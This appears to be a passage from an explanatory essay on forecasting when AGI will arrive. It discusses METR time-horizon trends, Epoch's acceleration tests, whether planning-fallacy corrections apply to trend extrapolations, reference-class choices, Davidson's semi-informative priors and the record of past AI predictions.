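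The evidence came from more than one pair of models, though. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since it published the original results, whereas a 207-day doubling time implies growth of about two and a half times. METR also warned in that note that people overstate how precise the measurements are. Its best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729.

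Forecast dates depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. A 167-hour working month is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If each doubling takes 207 days, a model reaches it in April 2028. If each takes 131 days, the date is June 2027, and at 89 days it is January 2027.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more systematic test. It fits eight curves to each of four measures of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index Epoch built from several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test. The slowest-growing curve is a single straight line. Others bend upwards at different rates, up to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another curve uses two separate lines, one for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for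 all other models.

A flexible curve can nearly always match past data, so Epoch judged curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting later models. It then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and measuring their errors again, until the data ran out. Epoch had decided in advance to rank curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. Nordhaus's formula, which fitted past costs but failed on new ones, would do badly in this kind of test.

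On three of the measures, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models on WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which may be why recent training methods haven't helped as much. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

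This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about how fast it will be from now on. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. These curves are close together over the data but far apart a few years later, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate. Epoch also chose the curves already knowing about reasoning models, while a forecaster at the start of 2024 would have had no reason to include a separate line for them. The three measures that accelerated give a lot of weight to programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

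If Epoch is right that part of the gain was a one-off jump, the 89-day doubling time may overstate the underlying pace, because a straight line through models from both sides of a jump is steeper than it would be without the jump. Anyone who extends that line assumes that advances like the arrival of reasoning models will keep happening.

### How trends break

Most technologies follow an *S-curve*, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then reaching a plateau. A long exponential trend is often a series of these curves, with a new technology taking over as the old one levels off. *The real cost of sequencing* explains this pattern for Moore's law and computer storage. An AI trend could keep its pace in the same way if new methods keep arriving in time, and reasoning models may be one such method.

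The plateau is hard to predict from early growth. If an exponential trend reaches the value *E* at some date, the standard S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of *L* reaches *E*/(1 + *E*/*L*). When the exponential is at 12 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is at 10.7 hours, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 hours is at almost exactly 12. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to tell these apart, even though the S-curve with the lower ceiling never reaches a working month and the other gets there almost as soon as the exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves, because when the data show no sign of slowing, tiny differences in the early points produce very different ceilings.

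Trends can also break because the effort behind them changes. Moore's law predicts progress from time alone, although the passage of time doesn't itself cause progress. Wright's law predicts it from cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues found that the two laws forecast about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If cost falls as cumulative production to the power −*w*, and cumulative production grows at a rate *g*, then cost falls at a rate of *w* × *g* a year. As long as *g* stays constant, the two laws give the same forecasts. If *g* halves, the rate of progress halves too, and forecasts from Moore's law will be too optimistic. Few technologies in Nagy and colleagues' data ever cut their production much, so the back-tests provide little evidence about what happens when investment falls sharply.

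For AI, the inputs include computing power, researchers' time and training methods. Kwa and colleagues expect that limits on computing power could slow the trend, while training models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, could speed it up. They also point out that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system arrives, the trend must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

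Many AI trends also rest on very few data points. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models. A forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same small sample, which adds to the error. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, estimating σ from *m* yearly changes multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated σ, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). With five yearly changes, the error doubles. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. In METR's case the shorter window gave the closer forecast, as it should if the pace had changed. A long window is best when the rate of progress is constant and a short one is best when it has recently shifted, but seven points are rarely enough to tell which is the case.

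Finally, a test can run out of hard tasks. Scores on an ordinary benchmark flatten near the maximum, which can look like an S-curve in the models' ability. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, has no maximum, but it becomes unreliable when a model completes nearly every task. The horizon then lies beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to infer it from a handful of failures. After METR added long tasks to its suite, the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times.

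In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert reports the model's horizon as at least 16 hours. Plotting that minimum as a measurement makes progress look slower than it was.

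Longer tasks take more work to build, partly because people have to complete them first to show how long they take. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The original study took 2,529 hours of human work to time its tasks. Having five people each complete the same month-long task would take 835 hours, about a third as much.

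## Whether a planning-fallacy correction applies to a trend

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, 2023) records a three-hour written debate about when AI will be able to do 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, invited three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question and still disagreed. Their median forecasts were four years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 years for Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and 40 years for Ege Erdil of Epoch AI.

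Cotra told Kokotajlo that his scenario made sense but that his timetable left "little room for Hofstadter's law". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the law, which is that things always take longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law itself. Erdil agreed, and thought Cotra's own forecast had the same fault. Kokotajlo asked whether they meant to multiply a forecast by some factor or to "add three years". Erdil said he would normally multiply, for AGI or any other forecast.

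Kokotajlo replied that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy. He thought it applied to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, not to those made by extending a trend. He said nobody halves the slope of a graph of Moore's law or solar power to allow for Hofstadter's law.

Kokotajlo corrected his own shortest scenarios for the planning fallacy. He could easily picture AGI arriving in 2025, two years away, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. Buehler's thesis students took 1.64 times as long as they predicted, a little less than his factor of two. A factor of four, as in Kahneman's textbook project, would have put the date in 2031. Kokotajlo was open to adding a few more years, but found it very implausible that he should add 15.

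Most of the 36-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts had little to do with Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo and Cotra both reasoned from how much computing power AGI would need and when developers would have it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, a model of that kind would turn out to have captured most of what mattered. He said that if he were sure of this, his forecast would be about the same as Cotra's. If such models were wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait, so he could have accepted everything Kokotajlo said about planning and still given a late date.

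### The double-counting argument

Kokotajlo made his point in a few sentences. Written out in full, with the step about past delays that his Moore's law example implies, the argument is:

1. The planning fallacy is an error people make when they plan, which means predicting a finish date by imagining the steps.
2. Extending a measured trend is a different method, with no list of steps to imagine.
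3. The slope of a measured trend already includes past delays, because it comes from the dates on which systems actually appeared.
4. So a forecaster who lengthens a trend forecast to allow for ordinary delays counts them twice.

Suppose a company plans to release a new model every six months, and each model doubles the time horizon of the one before. Each release takes 1.64 times as long as planned, so the real gap is 9.8 months. A forecaster who has only the company's plan should multiply six months by 1.64 to estimate the doubling time. A doubling time measured from the actual release dates is already 9.8 months, so multiplying it by 1.64 would count the delays twice and wrongly give 16.1 months.

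The planning fallacy may be confined to planning, but Hofstadter's law covers anything a person expects. Taken literally, though, the law can't correct a forecast. If things take longer than expected even after an allowance, no allowance is big enough. To get a usable number, a forecaster needs a record of past forecasts and how they turned out. The records that show consistent lateness are mostly of people predicting their own projects, and Buehler's outside observers expected the work to take longer than it did.

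Unlike project schedules, trend extrapolations don't have a record of consistent lateness that would justify a multiplier. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, while Meng and colleagues' energy technologies and METR's time horizons mostly improved faster than forecast. However, these records are mostly about costs, and the AI record is short.

Cotra's own forecasts are a small test of whether one correction could suit both methods. Around the time of the debate, she began funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI to reach the top of these tests in two to three years, because an earlier generation of benchmarks had lasted about that long. About a year later, she wrote that it looked more like a year to a year and a half. She had also expected a product that could book flights, reserve restaurants and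 shop for simple goods well enough for her to use it, but that hadn't appeared. So she was too pessimistic about the tests and too optimistic about the product. Doubling both waits would have improved the product forecast but made the test forecast worse. This is one person's account of her own predictions, and a reader disputed her view of how good the agents were, pointing to cybersecurity tasks on which models still failed nearly everything that took people more than 40 minutes.

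### What the slope leaves out

A trend includes delays only in what it measures. METR's time horizon tracks success on test tasks, so its trend includes delays from failed training runs and late data centres, but not the time companies need to turn a model that passes tests into one that does useful work. Kokotajlo said in the debate that he had misjudged this gap. He had assumed that at least one company would take the fastest route to AGI "with gusto", and he blamed this mistake partly on the planning fallacy. He thought it pushed his dates back by a few years. A forecaster who extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will do most remote jobs should add an allowance for this gap alone, based on how long such gaps have lasted.

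The slope also leaves out kinds of delay that hadn't happened while it was being measured. Habryka asked the three how much their forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing down. Kokotajlo had assumed that they wouldn't cause more than a year's delay, and said he hadn't looked into it much because he usually argued with people who disagreed with him by decades. Cotra included regulation and caution about public relations among the things that slow any important technology. If a government bans large training runs, the trend will slow for a reason that isn't reflected in the earlier data, so allowing for that isn't double counting.

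Cotra also gave a reason, unrelated to planning, to expect a slower trend. In 2023 companies could speed up progress by spending more on chips that manufacturers were already able to supply. She expected that within three or four years a training run would cost tens of billions of dollars, and that further growth would then need new data centres, chip factories and manufacturing equipment. Erdil's median scenario had a similar slowdown, with training runs growing for another five to ten years before reaching supply limits. These arguments concern what drives the trend, so other people can check them against spending and chip production, which they can't do with a general rule that things take longer than expected.

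### The same factor on a plan and on a trend

If a team plans to deliver a system in 24 months and overruns as much as the thesis students did, the work will take 24 × 1.64, or about 39 months. The factor comes from students, so it may be wrong for an AI company, but this kind of correction applies because the 24 months is a guess about work the team hasn't done yet.

With a trend, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go:

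*T* = *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

Here *h* is the current time horizon, *H* is the target and *D* is the doubling time. Going from the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, slightly less than METR's 131-day figure for models released since 2023, the wait is about 15 months.

Multiplying that by 1.64 gives 25 months. The number of doublings hasn't changed, so each doubling would have to take 6.6 months. Applying the correction therefore means predicting that AI progress is about to slow by nearly 40%.

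| | Plan | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 24 months | 3.8 doublings of 4 months, or 15 months |
| After multiplying by 1.64 | 39 months | 25 months |
| What the extra time represents | Work the team didn't foresee | A doubling time of 6.6 months |
| Where the evidence would come from | Similar projects that ran late | Measurements of the trend |

A doubling time of 6.6 months isn't absurd, since it is about 200 days and METR found 196 days for the whole period since 2019. A forecaster who thinks the recent pace is a temporary burst has good reason to use METR's longer figure, and will also get about 25 months. But she would be relying on METR's measurements, and the students' theses give the same answer only by coincidence. Multiplying the 196 days by 1.64 would give her 321 days, far above Kwa and colleagues' 95% range of 166 to 240 days for the long-run doubling time.

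The same 25 months could also come from a harder target. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 900 hours by then, or more than five months of work. So a forecaster who multiplies by 1.64 might believe that a month-long task isn't hard enough to count as AGI, rather than that progress will slow. That is a reasonable view, but people can only argue about it if she says which she means.

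A multiplier is also a poor way to account for the chance that a trend will break. Suppose a forecaster expects the target to be reached in 15 months, with a two-in-three chance of being right to within a factor of 1.5 either way. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that the trend breaks and the target takes at least ten years. Including that chance moves her median from 15 months to about 17, but it moves the date by which she is 80% sure the target will be reached from 21 months to around ten years. Multiplying by 1.64 would give 25 and 34 months, which is too late for the median and far too early for the 80% date. Erdil expressed his doubts in the debate in this form, giving one set of dates if the models based on computing power were right and much later ones if they were wrong.

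### Unknown obstacles and unknown accelerants

Sceptics can still argue that surprises usually cause delays. Under the published debate, a reader wrote that people often add a margin to their forecasts for unforeseen events. The reply was that surprises are a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, because they can also speed things up, but that many people widen it only towards later dates. The reader answered that surprises had mostly been blockers in the civil engineering projects and consumer products they had worked on, but had been fairly evenly balanced in Moore's law and solar panels, or had even helped more often than not. The response was that the planning fallacy applies to exactly the kinds of projects and products the reader had worked on, and that the bias lies in how people forecast them.

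The difference between bridges and solar panels probably comes from the forecaster's baseline. An engineer planning a bridge tends to imagine the work going smoothly, so most surprises are worse than the plan. Someone extending the cost trend of solar panels starts from an average of past years, in which some factories opened late and some researchers got lucky. A bad surprise has to be worse than usual to push progress below that trend, and a year with ordinary problems will fall near it.

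Cotra applied the worry to specific weaknesses, such as poor learning from new examples or erratic behaviour on strange inputs. She said that when the question is whether AGI will arrive within four years, uncertainty about any one of these pushes towards "more than four", because there is little room for it to push the other way. She is right about forecasts built from steps, because an obstacle the plan ignored may add time or turn out to need no work, but it can't make the plan shorter.

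More uncertainty can make an early date either more or less likely, depending on the forecaster's median. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is three years away, with a typical error of a factor of 1.35. If the errors follow a bell curve in the logarithm of the wait, she should give an 83% chance to arrival within four years. If her typical error grows to a factor of 2.2, the chance falls to 64%. For someone whose median is six years, the same increase in uncertainty raises the chance from 9% to 30%. In both cases, the added uncertainty moves the chance towards 50%. Erdil asked why Cotra's argument worked for four years and not for twenty, and Cotra said there were many more examples of big changes across society taking twenty years than taking four. Her answer is an argument from a reference class and needs its own evidence.

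Uncertainty about a trend lengthens the average wait a little. METR's doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days imply waits of 338, 498 and 745 days for a month-long horizon. Weighted equally, these waits average 527 days, about 6% longer than the middle one. This correction is justified because late misses are bigger than early ones, but it is about a tenth of the 64% that the thesis study would add.

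### The freedom to choose a trend

A stronger objection is that the forecaster chooses which trend to extend and where to stop. Starting from the same 12-hour measurement, a forecaster who uses METR's 89-day doubling time and a target of one working month gets about 11 months, while one who uses the 196-day figure and a target of a working year, about 2,000 hours, gets nearly four years. These choices change the answer by a factor of more than four, so an enthusiastic forecaster can bring the date forward considerably without planning a project or making an arithmetic mistake.

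A forecast based on a trend can also overrun. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the growth of computing power. Erdil's second-hand understanding was that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by around 2010. Cotra thought Moravec was "looking super good" because he had expected AI to become interesting once computers were powerful enough. Erdil pointed out that if the match came in 2037, around Cotra's median, it would have taken 49 years, more than twice the 22 that Moravec had forecast.

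Computing power kept growing at broadly the pace Moravec relied on. If Erdil's account is right, Moravec's mistake was in the endpoint, because he assumed that a computer as powerful as a brain would soon be able to do what a brain does. No chart of computing power could have shown whether that was true. Anyone who picks a level on METR's chart or Epoch's index to stand for AGI has the same problem.

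This freedom doesn't justify a standard multiplier, because a sceptic can use it too, by picking the slowest period and the hardest target. Kokotajlo's critics sometimes underestimated the pace of progress. In the debate, Erdil thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years and that individual AI companies might have revenue of about $30 billion a year in ten. A reader reviewing the debate a little over a year later expected the gold that same year and projected that OpenAI would reach that revenue in 2026. Erdil then cut his median for automating remote jobs from 40 years to 30.

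Instead of adding time, a forecaster can better limit this freedom by choosing the period and target before seeing the resulting date, as Epoch did when it decided in advance how it would rank its curves. She can also show the dates that other choices produce. If she has picked the steepest of several trends, there is a good case for moving part of the way back towards the others, since the steepest is the most likely to be steep partly by chance. The size of that adjustment depends on how far apart the trends are and how noisy each one is, and the record of late theses and roads contains no information about either.

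### Forecasts built like plans

In replies to readers in 2023, Kokotajlo described his AGI forecast as a mixture of plans and extrapolations. His shortest scenarios assumed that developers already had the ingredients and only had to assemble them, and he accepted that the planning fallacy applied to those "100%". His scenarios of five years and beyond came from extending lines on graphs. One reader thought he hadn't corrected the short scenarios enough, but agreed with him that Hofstadter's law doesn't apply to extending a curve. They disagreed about how much of the forecast was a plan rather than an extrapolation.

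The short scenarios seem to have run late. During the debate Kokotajlo sketched six dated stages, from a better model than GPT-4 in early 2024 to superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. He later said the sketch was a thought experiment and his median was about a year later. A reader who looked back on it thought the 2024 stages were somewhat too aggressive, and Kokotajlo has since written that some stages happened a few months late. That delay is small compared with the overruns in large construction projects, but it is in the direction that planning research would predict.

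*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, divides the route to superintelligence into milestones and estimates how long each will take. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman argued that building superintelligence would be an extremely complex project and that breaking it into a fairly simple set of milestones was "fertile territory for Hofstadter's Law". He thought the law should make people expect a later date before they looked at any details. He later wrote, in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, that he had misunderstood parts of the model, particularly the definition of a superhuman AI researcher. This misunderstanding doesn't weaken his point about milestones, which depends only on how the forecasters arrived at their estimates.

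Kokotajlo accepted the criticism in part. In a comment on Newman's essay, he wrote that if the forecast was "basically formed by doing something that looks like planning", it probably had a bias that he and his colleagues needed to correct, and that he wanted to think more about how far their method resembled planning. This is consistent with what he said in 2023. The correction should depend on how someone produced a date. A forecaster who draws a curve through test scores and then guesses how long the remaining steps will take has combined trend extrapolation with planning, and the guess may need a multiplier even though the curve doesn't.

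It isn't always obvious which part of a forecast is the plan. Estimating that a step will take two to fifteen years can feel like trend analysis if the forecaster has charts open, but the number still comes from imagining the work. *AI 2027* also predicts other people's work, whereas the thesis students predicted their own, so their factor of 1.64 may be too large even for the steps. Nobody has a record of completed routes to superintelligence from which to calculate a better factor.

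Kokotajlo also thought the trend limited how far a corrected plan could move his forecast. He told one reader in 2023 that he would accept doubling or tripling the plan's duration, but that if the right correction were tenfold he would "just ditch the plan and look at the graphs". If a trend on its own leads to AGI by 2032, a plan that slips to 2045 is no reason to expect AGI that late. This reasoning holds only if the level the trend reaches in 2032 is AGI. If systems at that level still need work to count as AGI, someone has to estimate how long that work will take, which means forecasting from a plan again.

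## Choosing a reference class when several fit

A forecaster who corrects a date using similar past cases has to decide which cases are similar. AGI is a research goal, a technology, a point on several rising trends and something people have often predicted too early. Each description groups it with different past cases, which lead to different dates.

An event belongs to many classes, and a given outcome is more common in some than in others. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In an example the Victorian logician John Venn made up, nine in ten English people who move to Madeira get worse, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so the two statistics lead to opposite predictions about whether he would get better there.

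Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. If there are records for hundreds of them, his doctor can use those. If there are only three, the doctor must use a broader class, and the rule doesn't determine which one, because neither English people nor tuberculosis patients are a subset of the other. The problem is harder for AGI, because its narrowest class, machines that can do most human intellectual work, has no agreed past members, and there are many ways to broaden it.

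Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also arises for people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies. On his account, every theory of probability either faces some version of it or gives too little guidance for decisions. He suggests treating all probabilities as conditional. Smith's chance of recovery given that he is English and his chance given that he has tuberculosis are then different quantities that don't conflict. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one the doctor should act on.

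### The dispute over the outside view

Arguments about AI have often depended on the choice of reference class. One sceptic dismissed predictions of a sudden leap in AI by classing them with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always been wrong. Others replied that the Industrial Revolution had produced a new world, and that AI might belong with flying machines, which people had also called impossible.

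The economist Robin Hanson used a reference class with numerical data, the past jumps in the world economy's growth rate. Growth became much faster after the invention of farming, and faster again after industrialisation. He extrapolated from these jumps to a future economy that doubles every week or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that one could just as easily class self-improving AI with the origin of life. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis".

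Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did. Their past essays were the same kind of work done by the same people. Yudkowsky's rule is that a new case belongs in a reference class only if it differs from the members no more than they differ from one another, and that otherwise the forecaster is drawing an analogy.

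No reference class for AGI passes this test, and Hanson's, with only two or three members, falls far short. But Yudkowsky's standard is more useful for deciding when to stop looking for evidence than where to start. A loose class can still show that a forecast requires an unusual event, even if it can't supply a multiplier.

Kokotajlo made a related complaint in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He had heard people use "outside view" for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He had also heard people call extending a trend the inside view if they had argued for that particular trend. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he heard involved a reference class, and thought the rest relied on the good reputation of reference-class forecasting.

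One of Kokotajlo's examples is a forecaster who doubles the time to AGI because he feels that things generally take longer than people expect. Kokotajlo calls this bias correction by intuition. It may be reasonable, but the experiments on past cases don't support it, because the forecaster hasn't consulted any past cases. The forecaster has also considered only one bias and guessed its size.

Some readers wanted to keep the terms "outside view" and "inside view" because they separate reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. That distinction is useful, but Kokotajlo's advice to name the method makes a forecast easier to check. If a forecaster lists the past cases behind a 2045 forecast, a critic can examine them, which isn't possible if the forecaster cites only "the outside view."

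### Ambitious research goals

Tom Davidson did name his reference classes, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that both Hájek and Hanson reviewed. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and who has since heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

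He started with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes before any trials that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). There were 64 failed years by the end of 2020, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance by 2036.

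But Laplace's rule also gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, and only a 1 in 65 chance of not arriving in 64 years. Davidson replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability* that he estimated from reference classes. In his preferred version, if the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of success at some point in the next *k* years is then

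*P* = *k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

If *N* is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. *N* is also roughly the number of years of research needed for an even chance of success.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 examples, with a median of 75 years to completion | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
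| Developments that transformed work and society | Assumes two so far | Below 1/130 |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Assumes ten transformative candidates, with less than half a success expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Records of how long they stayed open | About 1/170 |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least informative because solving one is so unlike building AGI. He gave most weight to the ambitious technologies, which are more relevant but have weaker statistics. Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine how much reliability to give up for a closer match.

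A forecaster could add the median of 75 years to 1956 and get 2031. But all 11 examples are successes, so the list leaves out fields where researchers are still trying or have given up. Davidson's conservative estimate of 1/300 allows for this, and implies only a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of research. Overall, he favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100, which give a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

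Progress may depend more on effort than on time, so Davidson also considered other definitions of a trial. When each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers counts as a trial, the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%, because AI research was growing unusually fast. When trials depend on the computing power used to develop AI systems, it rises to 15%. Davidson gave the time-based version and these two alternatives 30% of the weight each, and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

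A forecaster can use the same framework to update the weights on different reference classes. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/50 and 1/300. The chance of 64 failures by the end of 2020 is 43% under the first and 82% under the second, so the weights would have shifted only modestly towards the slower class, from 50:50 to about 35:65. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 7%.

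A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objected that the idea of a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense. Davidson's answer is that the model's results don't depend on the trials being real, because the model is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total time or effort that AGI will require. He thinks a different kind of distribution with similar inputs would give similar results.

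A bigger limitation is that the model deliberately leaves out evidence about AI progress. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a 2.6% chance by 2036, down from 4.2% six years earlier, even though METR's trend line steepened during those years. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* contrasts his figures with Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which considers how AI works and compares it with the human brain.

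### Past predictions of AI

AGI forecasts are also a reference class. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions and found that the most common were for 15 to 25 years ahead. It also found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Several people, including Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong supplied new figures for different groups.

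| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The group trying to build AGI gave the earliest dates, as we would expect from planning research, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Another possible reason is that optimists are more likely to choose that work.

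The record of failed AGI forecasts doesn't by itself justify adding decades to new ones, because before AGI arrives a prediction can only turn out to be too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and his overrun factor is already above three. But suppose 100 forecasters spread their dates evenly from 2000 to 2080, and AGI arrives in 2040. Their forecasts are unbiased, yet by 2026 about a third have failed and none has succeeded. Failures like Simon's show that some people were overconfident, but they can't show how late the average forecast will be.

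The collection also mixes different methods. Armstrong's case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* include both the Dartmouth conference and Kurzweil's forecasts. The Dartmouth organisers were predicting what they could achieve in a summer, whereas Kurzweil was extending trends in technology. The average of their errors wouldn't be a good correction for either kind of forecast. Models also did better than expert judgement in the case studies, which is another reason to keep the methods apart.

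Using technology cost curves as the reference class would mean treating AGI as a quantity that improves at a fairly steady rate. With this class, the back-test results for trend extrapolation support a wide forecast range and no multiplier.

### Five questions for sorting a forecast

These classes give different forecasts partly because they suit different questions. Davidson's class of ambitious technologies is useful to a forecaster who has neither a plan nor a trend. Once a forecaster has a date, a class is relevant if its dates were produced in the same way. Five questions help to decide whether to treat the date like a project schedule or like a trend.

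| Question | Typical answer for a project | Typical answer for a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the date? | The people doing the work | Someone measuring the whole field |
| Is the deliverable fixed in advance? | Yes, as a specified product | Yes, as a level on a scale |
| Can one team's failure stop the event? | Yes | No |
| Is there a measured series? | No, only a list of steps | Yes |
| Does the forecaster gain from an early date? | Often | Less often |

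It matters who made the estimate, because the records of overruns come mostly from people predicting their own work. Applying the thesis students' factor to an outsider's forecast could make it worse. The person who announces a date may not have estimated it, since a journalist may be repeating a company's schedule.

Neither an overrun factor from past projects nor a trend's error range helps much unless the definition of AGI is fixed. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, because hikers know when they are well inside it but can't say exactly when they entered. He notes that an article in *Nature* has already argued that current AI counts as AGI, though he would set the bar somewhat higher. If the definition can change, a forecaster can count a miss as a success, and a critic can count a success as a miss.

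It matters whether one team's delay can hold up the event, because the fastest of several teams may be on time even if most are late. Suppose five companies each plan to deliver in 24 months, but the typical company takes 1.64 times as long, or 39 months. If the logarithms of their durations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and their delays are independent, the first company will typically finish after about 22 months. If half of the variation in delays is common to all five, the first will typically finish after about 26 months. AI companies buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their delays probably overlap. Even so, multiplying the industry's planned 24 months by 1.64 would be much too large a correction in this example.

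A forecaster can replace imagined steps with a measured series only if the series measures the event being forecast, and Moravec's series for computing power didn't. If a forecaster uses a series for only part of the route to that event, only that part belongs in the trend reference class.

How far to trust a forecast depends partly on the forecaster's interest in the date. If a company raises money by promising AGI soon, even its trend-based forecasts may use the steepest available line. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Incentives can also favour late dates, for example if a company wants to avoid regulation or an academic wants to seem sober. Ord adds that people who worry about AI often emphasise early dates because those would be the most dangerous, even if they think later ones are more likely.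 Judging a forecast should therefore include considering any reason the forecaster has to prefer one date over another, not just money.

If the target is vague, it has to be settled first. When the answers conflict, where the estimate came from and whether a relevant series exists should usually count most, because they determine whether there is a planner's guess to correct. The number of teams affects how large the correction should be, and incentives affect how closely to check the forecaster's choices.

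### A forecast that fits both classes

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Forethought reports that he later said systems equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

One careful forecaster could treat Amodei's forecast as a project schedule, because he runs a company that is trying to build such systems, knows its plans, and benefits if investors expect success soon. The schedule would run three years, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027. The thesis students' factor of 1.64 would extend it to almost five years, or to the end of 2029.

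Another forecaster could point out that his prediction covered the whole industry. A rival could build the system if Anthropic failed, and he may have based his estimate on years of measured progress. She would not multiply his timeline, but she would widen the range around his date and check whether he had chosen an unusually steep trend. She might also say that his target is too vague to test.

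Both forecasters can agree on every fact about Amodei and still disagree about how to treat his predicted date. He is an insider predicting progress in his field, and neither late theses nor solar prices show how accurate such predictions are.

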